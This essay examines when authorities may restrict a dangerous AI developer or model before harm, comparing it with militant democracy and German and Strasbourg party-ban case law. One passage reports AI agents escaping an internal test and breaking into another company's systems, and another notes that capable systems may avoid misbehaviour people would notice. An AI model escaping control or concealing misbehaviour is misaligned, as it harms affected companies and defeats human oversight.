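# When Is It Justified to Restrict a Dangerous AI Developer or Model Before Harm Occurs?

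## What does it mean to restrict an AI actor before it does harm?

A preemptive restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding order, issued by a public authority before harm has occurred, that limits an AI developer or model because of harm it may cause. It can apply to any AI actor, meaning a company, laboratory, state body or other operator that develops or deploys an AI system. Governments have long had the power to ground aircraft, suspend drilling and close chemical plants, but using such powers against AI is new. In June 2026, a directive from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from every user. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study by the legal scholar Oren Perez of how law halts dangerous systems, opens with this episode.

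Punishment requires proof of what the defendant did, whereas a preemptive restriction depends on a forecast. The difference is harder to see when past harm supplies the evidence for the forecast. In March 2019, days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the model. Perez notes that it did this before any finding of cause. The order was meant to prevent another crash, and nearly all the aircraft it grounded had never hurt anybody.

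Licensing also comes before harm, but it applies to everyone who wants to carry on an activity and accuses no one. Miotti (2025), of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes such a scheme for AI in *Taking control*. Any company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first have to produce evidence that the model is safe, as operators in the nuclear industry do. Miotti treats the power to halt development in an emergency as a separate instrument, with its own system for detecting danger and raising the alarm. Separating the two makes sense because a regulator can refuse a license for lack of evidence alone, but an authority that singles out one AI actor needs a trigger (the fact or finding that the law requires before it may act) and a standard of proof (how sure it must be that the facts meet the trigger).

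A voluntary pause involves no order. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest danger level for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls, but continued developing the model. Miotti objects to relying on voluntary pauses alone, because a company that sets its own limits also decides how much risk is worth taking, and may drop the limits if it thinks a competitor is being more reckless. Some cases fall between a voluntary pause and an order. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had delayed another release at the government's request, under protest. This was not a preemptive restriction under the definition used here, though a developer that expects an order if it refuses may see little difference between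 a request and an order.

### What an order can reach

The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training, the process of running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

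Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. An authority that wants to stop training therefore has a large, conspicuous target, whereas stopping people from using a finished model may mean targeting many small clusters.

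Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet. The developer can monitor this traffic, slow it down or cut it off. It can also add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards come from training the model to refuse, while others are separate programs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it placed filters in front of the model that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. A jailbreak is a way of getting help that the safeguards are meant to block.

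Once the weights leave the developer's control, whether through theft or publication, anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters, and the developer can't switch that copy off. Even a lawful and well-founded order to the developer can therefore come too late to have any effect. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how companies can pull back models already in use, acknowledges that its methods work only while the developer keeps control of the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about government action and urges governments to ensure that developers secure the weights before sufficiently capable systems exist.

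### The range of measures

Preemptive restrictions run from requests that a developer would barely notice to measures that could end its business.

| Measure | What it may involve | Can the authority undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Staff interviews, test results, inspectors on site | Yes, though officials keep what they have learned |
| Added safeguards | Filters on outputs, limits on the model's use of outside tools | Yes |
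| Slower or limited access | Caps on requests, bans on some users, access for approved users only | Yes |
| Suspended deployment | Withdrawal from the market until an independent review | The service can return; its customers may not |
| Halted training | An end to a training run, or a bar on starting one | Training can resume from a saved copy; the lost time is gone |
| Seized weights or hardware | Confiscation of chips, removal or destruction of the weights | Chips can go back; destroyed weights cannot |

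At the mild end, Wasil and colleagues recommended that governments regularly interview employees of frontier developers and that auditors be stationed inside the companies, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These steps don't stop a developer from doing anything, but they produce the evidence an authority would need before taking harsher action, which is a good reason to have them in place early.

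The middle of the table draws heavily on *Deployment Corrections*, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote for companies acting on their own initiative, though a regulator could order most of the same steps. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly cap on customer requests, and users build software agents that run unattended for long periods. Journalists then discover that someone has used such agents against the government of a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except listed critical users, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls. The example shows that an authority can do a lot without ordering a shutdown, provided that someone has drawn up the list of critical users beforehand.

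The effects of a suspension can last long after it ends, even though it is easy to reverse on paper. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to studies Perez cites. A suspended frontier AI developer would worry about similar lasting losses if its rivals stayed on the market.

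It is also hard to verify that a developer has destroyed a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The company proved its compliance with its own sworn statement. Barnett describes the verified deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way. Since a deletion order permanently takes the model from a developer that obeys but does almost nothing to stop one that has kept a copy, it is hard to see when it would be the right order to make first.

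The severity of a measure is also a poor guide to what is at stake in delaying it. A temporary bar on publishing a model's weights is a fairly modest order that an authority can lift at any time, but if the developer publishes the weights before the order is made, the publication can't be undone.

### Five questions for any power to stop

Perez argues that the familiar image of a "kill switch" is misleading because it makes stopping look like an engineering problem. He says any power to stop something requires answers to four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are easy for the emergency button on an escalator. It stops the escalator, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. The questions are harder for a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent,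 so the law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators.

With AI, it is often uncertain what to restrict and who can do it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can be restricted in at least six places: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and work stopped at one can continue at another. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defenses, but it did not know where the attack came from and had no control over the agents. OpenAI, which did control them, took four more days to trace the attack to them.

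The main problem with the evidence is that the developer designs the tests, interprets the results and has a large financial interest in what they show. Perez finds that existing rules often leave the regulated company to judge whether it has crossed the line that would require it to stop. Having an official decide on secret or thin information is also flawed. The June 2026 dispute was partly about evidence, since the government relied on a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow and already known.

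Perez was mainly concerned with systems that are already running and going wrong. When an AI actor has not yet harmed anyone, the question of evidence matters far more, and mistakes are more likely. His four questions therefore need a fifth, about when the restriction ends. In his proposals for reform, he recommends that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and that each order state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. A sunset is the date on which an order, or the law behind it, lapses unless renewed. A reopening condition is what the restricted actor must show to have the order lifted. Both matter most for an interim order, which takes effect at once and is reviewed only afterwards.

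### Waiting for proof and acting without it

A power to restrict AI actors before they do harm can fail by leaving alone an actor that goes on to cause harm (a missed alarm) or by restricting one that would not have caused it (a false alarm). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

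The argument for acting early is strongest where the harm would be both enormous and irreversible. Miotti argues that waiting until a risk has materialized makes no sense when the risk is human extinction. Barnett adds that there may be no recognizable last moment to act, because nobody knows how capable a model will be before it is trained, or how capable it must be to drive the creation of more dangerous successors. Control also gets harder as training methods improve. By the estimates Barnett collects, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, which puts dangerous training within reach of smaller and less visible groups of chips. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, points out that a more capable system may be better at avoiding misbehavior that people would notice. On this view, a clean record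 would offer little reassurance, and a skeptical judge might not be convinced of the danger until the catastrophe had happened.

This reasoning applies equally to a developer whose models are harmless. If a clean record proves nothing because a dangerous system might have one too, then no developer can clear itself. The definitions can also stretch to cover harmless models. Barnett counts as "catastrophically dangerous" any model that could cause catastrophe directly, any that could substantially help to build such a model, and any that someone could modify to do either. It would be hard to name a frontier model that certainly falls outside that definition. An official with power to restrict any model that fits it could choose almost any target. Since the evidence would not settle the choice, the official might act on a political grudge or a wish to favor a competitor.

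Even officials acting in good faith may restrict too readily. The public will blame them for failing to stop a dangerous model, but the mistake of restricting a safe one tends to stay hidden, because no one gets to see that the model would have done no harm. Courts may not correct this bias. In 2010 a federal judge blocked the Interior Department's suspension of deepwater drilling as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this did not breach the injunction.

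Neither argument proves quite as much as it seems to. Barnett mainly recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring developers to report on their models' abilities, and he says these steps do not amount to a halt. His argument for acting soon supports keeping the option of restraint open, but it does not establish when a government should use that option against a particular company. The fear of abuse is a much weaker objection to a reporting duty that covers every large developer than to an indefinite ban on one of them.

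Miotti proposes to escape the dilemma by making developers prove their models are safe before they proceed. But he also says that no one has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for them. If he is right about the tests, a developer could not prove its model safe even if it was, and the licensing scheme would amount to a ban. If the government instead had to prove danger using the same tests, it might never be able to stop anyone.

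## What is militant democracy, and why does it allow acting early?

European democracies faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when parties that meant to abolish elections were competing in them. If a government waited for proof, it might lose power first, but acting sooner meant suppressing people who had broken no law. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the rights of people who would use those rights to abolish it, before they succeed. Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who left Germany after the Nazis took power, coined the term in 1935 and set out the doctrine two years later in two articles for the *American Political Science Review*.

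### Fascism as a technique

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, argued that fascism was a technique for gaining and holding power, not a philosophy. Its program was vague and could come later; Italy's fascists marched on Rome before they had written one. The technique depended on the freedoms that democracies gave every party. Fascists used free speech to discredit the government and seats in parliament to obstruct its work, then blamed democracy for the resulting chaos. All of this could be legal, and Loewenstein called the mechanism of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city".

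Meanwhile the party leaders' bodyguards and the stewards at party meetings grew into uniformed militias. Their parades intimidated other citizens, and their members came to put the party above the state. By the time such a movement openly defies the authorities, Loewenstein wrote, the state's response "usually comes too late", because ministers fear starting a civil war.

Loewenstein's main example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that fell to Hitler in 1933. Its parliament passed a law to protect the republic in 1922, after the assassination of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, but Bavaria defied the law and judges hostile to the republic limited its effect. After the election of September 1930, the government could amend the constitution only with the votes of the parties it wanted to restrain. A national ban on political uniforms, imposed in the spring of 1932, lasted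 less than two months. Loewenstein acknowledged that Weimar fell for many reasons, including the Treaty of Versailles and secret help for the Nazis from the army and big business. These causes weaken the example, since judges and officers who sympathized with the republic's enemies might have left stronger laws unenforced.

### The remedies of 1937

The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorts the anti-fascist laws of Europe's democracies into fourteen groups. Many targeted force or the threat of it by banning militias, political uniforms and illegal weapons. Others kept extremists out of the civil service or subversive propaganda out of the army. The harshest let governments dissolve parties, confiscate their property and punish people for disparaging democratic institutions. Loewenstein also wanted a special political police. He reported without objection that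 most party bans allowed members to be found guilty by association, even without proof that they knew of the party's aims.

He most admired the laws of Czechoslovakia. A 1933 statute let its government dissolve any party whose activity it considered "apt to endanger" the republic, though an administrative court had the final decision.

Loewenstein thought the right time to pass such laws was shortly after Hitler took power, and that countries which delayed found it harder to stop movements that were already established. He did not compare early and late cases systematically. Finland is probably his best example. In 1930, under pressure from the far-right Lapua movement, its parliament passed laws that drove the Communists out of politics. When the Lapua movement attempted an armed uprising, the government used the same laws against it. Finland remained a democracy, and a legal fascist party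 stayed small.

Estonia's history supports Loewenstein's argument much less. In 1934 the country's president, Konstantin Päts, used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then ruled through a single party. Loewenstein called this "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods" and expected normal government to return, but Päts's regime still banned opposition parties when the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940.

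Loewenstein wanted the suspension of rights to be temporary, but the only end point he named was "a better social adjustment" to the technological age. Until then he favored a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy run by liberal-minded men. Wordliczek (2026), in *Can AI Save Democracy?*, judges this remedy no better than the problem it was meant to solve. *Democratising militant democracy?*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, criticizes Loewenstein for responding pragmatically to fascism without ever working out a moral justification.

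### The German Basic Law

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, made the doctrine permanent. Article 9 prohibits associations that break the criminal law or work against the constitutional order or international understanding. Under Article 18, people who abuse certain freedoms, such as speech, press and assembly, to fight the "free democratic basic order" forfeit those freedoms. Article 21 makes parties unconstitutional if, judging by their aims or their supporters' behavior, they seek to undermine or abolish that order or to endanger the country's existence.

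The Basic Law also took the most serious decisions away from the government of the day. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party or declare that someone has forfeited a right. Other associations have less protection, because an interior minister can ban them and the courts review the ban afterwards.

*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) contrasts the German model with an American one, in which the state punishes anti-democratic acts but lets ideas compete freely. Germany also acts against ideas that oppose its basic order. Article 21 does not specify how close a party must be to success, so the Court had to decide whether it could ban a party with no hope of winning. Since a 2017 amendment, the Court has also been able to take the milder step of cutting off a party's public funding, as it did to the far-right party Die Heimat in January 2024.

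### The argument, premise by premise

The Dutch constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh offered a clearer justification than Loewenstein's in a 1936 lecture, which Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie*, develops into a full theory. In a democracy, voters can reverse a decision they come to regret. The exception is a decision to abolish democracy, because it destroys the means of reversing it. Combined with Loewenstein's view of timing, the argument runs as follows:

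1. Some political actors intend to use their freedom to end everyone's freedom.
2. They have a real chance of succeeding by lawful means.
3. If they succeed, the people will have no peaceful way to undo the result.
4. The stronger these actors grow, the fewer means of resistance remain.
5. Restricting them early would work, and would do less damage than the danger it averts.
6. A democracy may limit some people's political rights in order to preserve everyone's.

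If all six premises hold, a democracy may act before its enemies take power. The last premise is moral. The others are wholly or partly empirical, so a government that judges them correctly for one movement could still misjudge them for another.

A party's intentions are hard to establish once it learns what the law forbids. In Czechoslovakia, Konrad Henlein reorganized the banned German National Socialists as a new party that carefully obeyed the law, so its conduct gave little evidence of what it would do with power. In 1935 it won 44 seats, one fewer than the largest party in the governing coalition.

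Rijpkema's statement that the people can "never (peacefully) repair" the choice to give up democracy is too strong. It is partly true by definition, since a people without elections cannot vote to restore them, but dictatorships do end, sometimes peacefully. Spain negotiated its way to democracy after Franco died in 1975, and in 1988 Chileans voted to deny General Pinochet another term in a referendum his regime had called. The people do lose any assured way back, and may have to wait decades for the ruler to die, lose a war or give in. This is still a powerful reason to act early, but irreversibility is a matter of degree, to be weighed like any other harm.

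A party's growth does not by itself prove that time to resist it is running out. Weimar supports the premise that resistance gets harder with time, but in Loewenstein's own account of Belgium, the growth of the fascist Rexist party provoked its opponents to unite. The Rexists won more than 10 percent of the vote in 1936. The following April their leader, Léon Degrelle, forced a by-election in Brussels, expecting to show how popular he had become. Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland ran against him for the government parties and beat him badly. Some scholars also expect competition for votes to moderate extremists. Baume and Ragazzoni cite the political theorist Nancy Rosenblum for this view, and others who argue that including extremist parties fosters their democratic spirit more than ostracizing them does.

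It is also uncertain whether bans work. Loewenstein conceded that banned parties often re-formed under another name. Rijpkema replies with research by the British political scientist Tim Bale and others, which found that the successors of Vlaams Blok in Belgium and Refah in Turkey were less anti-democratic than the originals, and that the leader of the Basque party Batasuna began a move toward peace after Spain banned it. These are only a few cases, and nobody knows what the parties would have done without a ban. The Turkish example is also weaker now. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah politician, helped found the AKP in 2001, and as the country's leader he has since greatly weakened its courts, press and opposition.

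### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen rejected the moral premise. In 1932, with the Weimar Republic close to collapse, he wrote that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. He acknowledged that democracy is the form of government that defends itself least against its adversaries, but he thought democrats should stay true to their flag as the ship went down and hope that the idea of liberty would rise again. The Nazis persecuted Kelsen, who was of Jewish origin, but he held to this view after the war.

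Baume and Ragazzoni trace Kelsen's refusal to four commitments. He believed that nobody can prove a political value to be absolutely true, so a democracy must give every opinion equal regard. He concluded that the majority should decide, that it should seek compromise with the minority, and that everyone should be free to compete for support. Baume and Ragazzoni think he was too optimistic, because he never properly explained why a majority would restrain itself or what happens to a minority that has no prospect of winning.

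Kelsen would tolerate the peaceful expression of anti-democratic ideas but not the use of force, so he could have accepted many of Loewenstein's remedies, including the bans on militias and illegal weapons. Their main disagreement was over movements that pursue dictatorship only through speeches and votes. Kelsen admitted that it is hard to distinguish spreading an idea from preparing a coup, but he thought a democracy had to draw that line and accept the danger of doing so.

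The best reply to Kelsen starts from his own premise that the minority must have a full chance to become the majority, because today's majority may be wrong. A majority that abolishes elections takes this chance away from everyone who later disagrees, including its own members who change their minds. A defender of Kelsen could answer that officials who forbid voters to abolish elections also take a choice away from them, and that government by the people can't reasonably appoint guardians over the people.

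Kelsen's point about the will of the majority doesn't apply to an early ban, but his demand for equal treatment does. A government that bans a party with 5 percent of the vote excludes a minority because it predicts that the party would one day win and abuse its victory. In *Democratic equality and militant democracy*, Vinx (2020) discusses the objection that militant democracy violates political equality. A government that waits until the party is large has better evidence of the danger, but by then it must silence many more voters. Germany now faces this problem with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which has the support of about a fifth of the electorate. An article on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2026) cites Kelsen to argue that no true democrat can support militant democracy in principle.

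The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller separates the danger that a democracy will damage itself from Kelsen's theory of values. His survey of the field, *Protecting Popular Self-Government from the People?* (2016), describes the fear that governments will come to resemble the enemies they fight, and calls this a "genuine paradox". He suggests a skeptic might add that ordinary politics nearly always handles anti-democratic challenges successfully, and that when it fails, no special law will stop democracy's decline. Bans would then be either unnecessary or useless. Müller is not a skeptic about militant democracy, and Finland's experience seems to contradict the skeptic's empirical claim. The Finnish government faced an armed rising it could still defeat, and the laws it already had helped it do so. One success does not show how common such cases are.

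### Limits that protect the target

More recent defenders have tried to justify a much narrower power than Loewenstein's. In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Kirshner starts from the rights of the people the state restricts. Anti-democrats are still citizens with a claim to take part in politics. Restricting them may be justified when they threaten other people's ability to participate, but the restriction should go no further than protecting those people requires. Even a justified restriction wrongs anti-democrats to some extent, so a ban on even a splinter group has what Kirshner calls democratic costs. Those who impose a restriction also have a responsibility to work toward a politics that includes everyone again.

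A defender of early action would object that this restraint may make the government wait until it can no longer win. Kirshner's theory partly addresses this objection because it allows a government to start with mild measures and reserve exclusion for graver threats. It helps less if only a ban would work and the evidence for one is still weak.

Rijpkema would limit the power to restrict parties to those that threaten a democracy's ability to correct its own mistakes. This ability depends on regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech. A party that wants harsh or foolish policies but would leave all of these intact is not a legitimate target. He rejects requiring parties to endorse a list of liberal values before they may compete, because such a broad test invites abuse.

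He also argues that the state gains the right to intervene as soon as an anti-democratic threat appears, but should normally wait until the danger exceeds the harm a ban would do to democracy. He considers a ban too early when a party has just been founded, and cites the United Communist Party of Turkey, whose ban the European Court of Human Rights condemned. He considers it too late once the votes that will bring a party to power are being counted, which was roughly the situation in Algeria when the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win. Between these extremes, he lets the government choose when to act, subject to a court's final decision. The rule doesn't specify how to measure the danger or the harm, so two honest governments with the same facts could reach opposite answers.

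The Loop objects that Kirshner and Rijpkema use existing institutions as their baseline, which is a problem if those institutions already exclude some people. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn that democracies may now suffer "death by a thousand cuts", and that techniques that worked before may not stop this. Rijpkema could answer that his test covers any party that gradually rigs elections or stifles criticism, whatever it says about democracy. That answer works for a party in opposition, but a party in government may control the officials who would have to bring the case.

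### Who chooses the enemy?

The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman object to militant democracy itself in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017). As Baume and Ragazzoni report their argument, self-government always carries some political risk, and trying to remove that risk can be more dangerous than the risk itself. Someone must decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, and this decision determines who belongs to the political community. The community cannot make it democratically without already assuming who its members are, and no earlier rule can settle it. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman conclude that the choice contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness". Those in power could then use it to exclude ordinary rivals, and would themselves damage democracy as its enemies would. They would prefer the law to prohibit particular actions rather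 than particular actors.

Baume and Ragazzoni reply that democracies do draw such lines by democratic means. In a referendum in February 2020, Swiss voters extended their anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. This example shows that citizens can agree on a general rule about conduct, but it is a weak answer to the objection because the law named no party and took away nobody's right to compete for office. It also prohibits actions, which is the kind of restriction Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman prefer.

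General wording doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In 1936 the Swiss government proposed a law banning the Communist Party by name. After a public outcry, legislators changed it to ban all subversive movements. Loewenstein welcomed the change but noted that Finland, Latvia and Lithuania had written their laws in general terms even though Communists were the obvious target. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed all subversive movements in 1933 and the next year crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution.

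A better reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that it would apply equally to many other areas of law, where courts use vague standards and people can argue about whether a judge has applied one correctly. A narrow test such as Rijpkema's, with published reasons and an appeal, makes it harder to act on a grudge than if a minister's opinion that a party is dangerous were enough. Such a test can't remove judgment altogether, and the fear of abuse remains a strong reason to limit the decision-maker's powers.

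### Defending democracy by other means

In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018), the political scientists Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman object that militant democracy distrusts ordinary people, and they call it elitist because it gives a few people the power to exclude others from politics. Loewenstein's articles support this criticism. He wrote that liberal democracy suited only "the political aristocrats among the nations", and he feared the emotions of the masses. But his history of Weimar gives little reason to trust the elites instead, since he blamed judges, generals and businessmen for helping to bring the republic down.

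*Democratic Self-Defense* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, accepts that the charges of arbitrariness and elitism expose problems in Loewenstein's account, but doubts that they rule out every form of militant democracy. Citizens could, for instance, adopt the rule themselves in advance and make it cover the powerful as well as outsiders. That would answer the charge of elitism in principle, though judges or officials would still have to apply the rule.

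Malkopoulou and Norman call Kelsen's approach the procedural model. They think it avoids the exclusions of militant democracy but ignores the social conditions that make democracies unstable. They prefer a social model, which keeps the political process open and is meant to ensure that nobody lives under another's arbitrary power. On this view, economic security and political inclusion protect democracy better than bans do, because they give people fewer reasons to support its enemies.

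Social reform takes years, and a government facing a party on the verge of power may not have that long. But reform is compatible with bans, and a country that started reform early might never need a ban. In Scandinavia between the wars, Social Democrats expanded social security, and fascist parties won no seats in any national parliament up to 1937. By Loewenstein's count, however, Sweden, Norway and Denmark had also banned political uniforms in 1933, so their success does not show which kind of defense mattered more.

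## How serious and how near must a danger be before courts allow a party ban?

Courts have set very different thresholds for banning a party. In the 1950s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned two parties without requiring evidence that they could succeed. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) added a requirement of potentiality, meaning that a party can be banned only if it has some real prospect of achieving its anti-democratic aims. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, also looks for imminence, meaning that the feared harm must be close in time, but it has interpreted this loosely.

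### Two bans in the 1950s

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1949. Its best-known speaker was Otto Ernst Remer, an officer who had helped put down the July 1944 plot against Hitler. In May 1951 the SRP won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony, and that November the federal government asked the Constitutional Court to ban it. The Court banned the party in October 1952, and its members of parliament lost their seats. The Court inferred from the leaders' pasts, the party's internal organization and its propaganda that the party wanted to restore something like Nazi rule, and did not take its program at face value.

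The SRP was growing, so it might have met a test of capacity if the Court had applied one, but the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) probably would not have. The government applied to ban the KPD in the same month, but the judges took nearly five years to decide. During that time the party's share of the national vote fell to 2.2 percent, and it lost all its seats in the Bundestag, the lower house of the federal parliament. The Court banned it anyway in August 1956. It ruled that communist beliefs alone did not justify a ban, because a party also had to take an actively combative, aggressive stance toward the constitutional order. But the party did not need to have any prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

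This rule meant that judges did not have to make a difficult forecast. It also meant that a party could not defend itself by showing that it was weak, even though weakness is the clearest sign that a ban is unnecessary.

### The case that informants ruined

The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party, has been before the Court three times. In 2001 the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, all applied to ban it. The Court ended the case in March 2003 without ruling on the party's aims. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) attributes this mainly to the intelligence services' informants in the party's upper ranks. The applications quoted some of them as evidence, so the state might have been helping to produce the extremism it complained of. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, but a decision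 against a party needs a two-thirds majority, so the three who objected could end the case.

The 2017 judgment turned much of the three judges' reasoning into rules. The authorities must stop using informants on a party's national and state executive committees by the time they announce that they intend to apply for a ban. The applicant must show that its evidence does not come from informants, and the state may not spy on the party's legal strategy. A serious breach normally ends the case, unless the need to prevent the danger clearly outweighs it.

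Under these rules, the state has to give up its best sources in the party's leadership just when it considers the party most dangerous. Without the rules, though, nobody could be sure whose plans the evidence revealed.

### Potentiality

The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013, and this time the Court ruled on the substance. It had little doubt about the NPD's aims. The party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, with an inferior legal status for everyone else. When a German journalist from an immigrant family asked the deputy chairman what he would do with people like her, he said they would get a deportation order. The Court also found that the party worked systematically toward its goals, but it unanimously refused the ban.

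The Court refused the ban because of how it interpreted the word "seek" in Article 21 of the Basic Law, which applies to parties that "seek" to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. It held that a party seeks this only if it makes planned and sustained efforts and there are "specific and weighty indications" that they could succeed. The efforts need not be illegal. Nor must the party already pose a concrete danger, because the purpose of a ban is to stop such dangers from arising. The test protects a party only if its success is entirely unlikely. Even this low requirement was an open departure from the KPD ruling.

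Judges assess potentiality by considering all the circumstances together, including a party's membership, money, organization, election results, allies, public offices and methods. The NPD was weak on nearly all of these. It had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and held no seats in the Bundestag or any state parliament. It had about 350 of more than 200,000 local council seats and fewer than 6,000 members, down from 28,000 in 1969. No other party in the parliaments would work with it. Its campaigns against asylum seekers sometimes drew crowds, but attendance at one series of rallies fell from about 600 to 120 once it became obvious that the NPD was behind them.

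A party can also show potentiality through violence, which the Court treats as a weighty sign that the party may succeed. Creating an "atmosphere of fear" that keeps people out of politics counts too, even if only in one region. The Bundesrat therefore cited places it said the NPD dominated. One was Jamel, a tiny village where right-wing extremists had become the majority, but the Court considered it a special case. Another was the town of Anklam, where the party held only two of 25 council seats.

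The Bundesrat's evidence of crime failed mostly because it did not link the crimes to the party. A party is always responsible for the conduct of its leaders. It is responsible for ordinary members only if they acted in a political context and it approved or condoned what they did, and for supporters outside the party only if it influenced or endorsed their conduct. The Court would not hold the NPD responsible for the 1,031 offenses against asylum seekers' homes in 2015 merely because its propaganda had helped create a hostile climate. That left about 20 violent incidents in more than ten years, most of them scuffles at the edges of political events.

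The judgment shows that a threshold exists but gives only a rough idea of where it lies, because the NPD fell so far short of it. It also shows that a party's capacity can change while a case is pending. When the Bundesrat applied, the NPD had members in the state parliaments of Saxony and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, but voters removed them in 2014 and 2016, before the Court ruled. A different party could look harmless when the authorities were deciding whether to apply, then grow formidable by the time of the judgment.

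### A milder step for a weak party

The Court remarked in 2017 that the constitution allowed no sanction short of a ban, and that parliament could change this. Parliament amended the constitution within months, and in 2024 the Court applied the amendment to Die Heimat, the renamed NPD, cutting off its public funding for six years and ending its tax advantages. The Court's findings about the party's aims and systematic work were much the same as in 2017, but the new provision did not require potentiality, meaning a possibility that the party could achieve its aims.

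Because the party was no stronger than in 2017, the finding against it still could not justify a ban, but it was enough to withdraw the party's subsidies. This seems right in principle, because a party without subsidies can still campaign and its supporters can still vote for it. But dropping the capacity requirement makes the measure easier to use against small parties that threaten nobody, so judges have to assess a party's aims especially carefully.

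### Refah and the meaning of "imminent"

The leading Strasbourg case concerned a party far stronger than the NPD. Refah, the Islamist Welfare Party, became the largest party in Turkey's parliament in 1995, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister of a coalition government the next year. Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, a case summary for law students, mentions a 1997 opinion poll that projected the party might win 67 percent of the vote at the next election. In May 1997 the chief prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to close Refah. Erbakan resigned in June, and in January 1998 the court dissolved the party and barred him and several colleagues from leading any party for five years.

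Refah complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the ban violated its freedom of association. It lost by four votes to three in 2001. The dissenting judges found the measures disproportionate, according to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. The court's 17-judge Grand Chamber then upheld the ban unanimously in its judgment, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003).

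The Grand Chamber reasoned that a state cannot be required to wait until a party has seized power and begun to put an anti-democratic policy into effect. By then the damage may be under way, and the state has a duty to protect the people whose rights it would violate. But the state must have grounds for acting early, and the judges looked for three things:

- plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent;
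- leaders' and members' acts and speeches that could be attributed to the party as a whole;
- a clear picture, from those acts and speeches, of a society incompatible with democracy.

The evidence of Refah's aims came largely from speeches. Its leaders had called for Islamic law and for separate legal systems for different religious communities, and some had not ruled out force. The speeches were fairly easy to attribute to the party because the speakers included Erbakan and other senior figures. The party had put several of them forward for important posts and took no action against them until the prosecutor had started proceedings.

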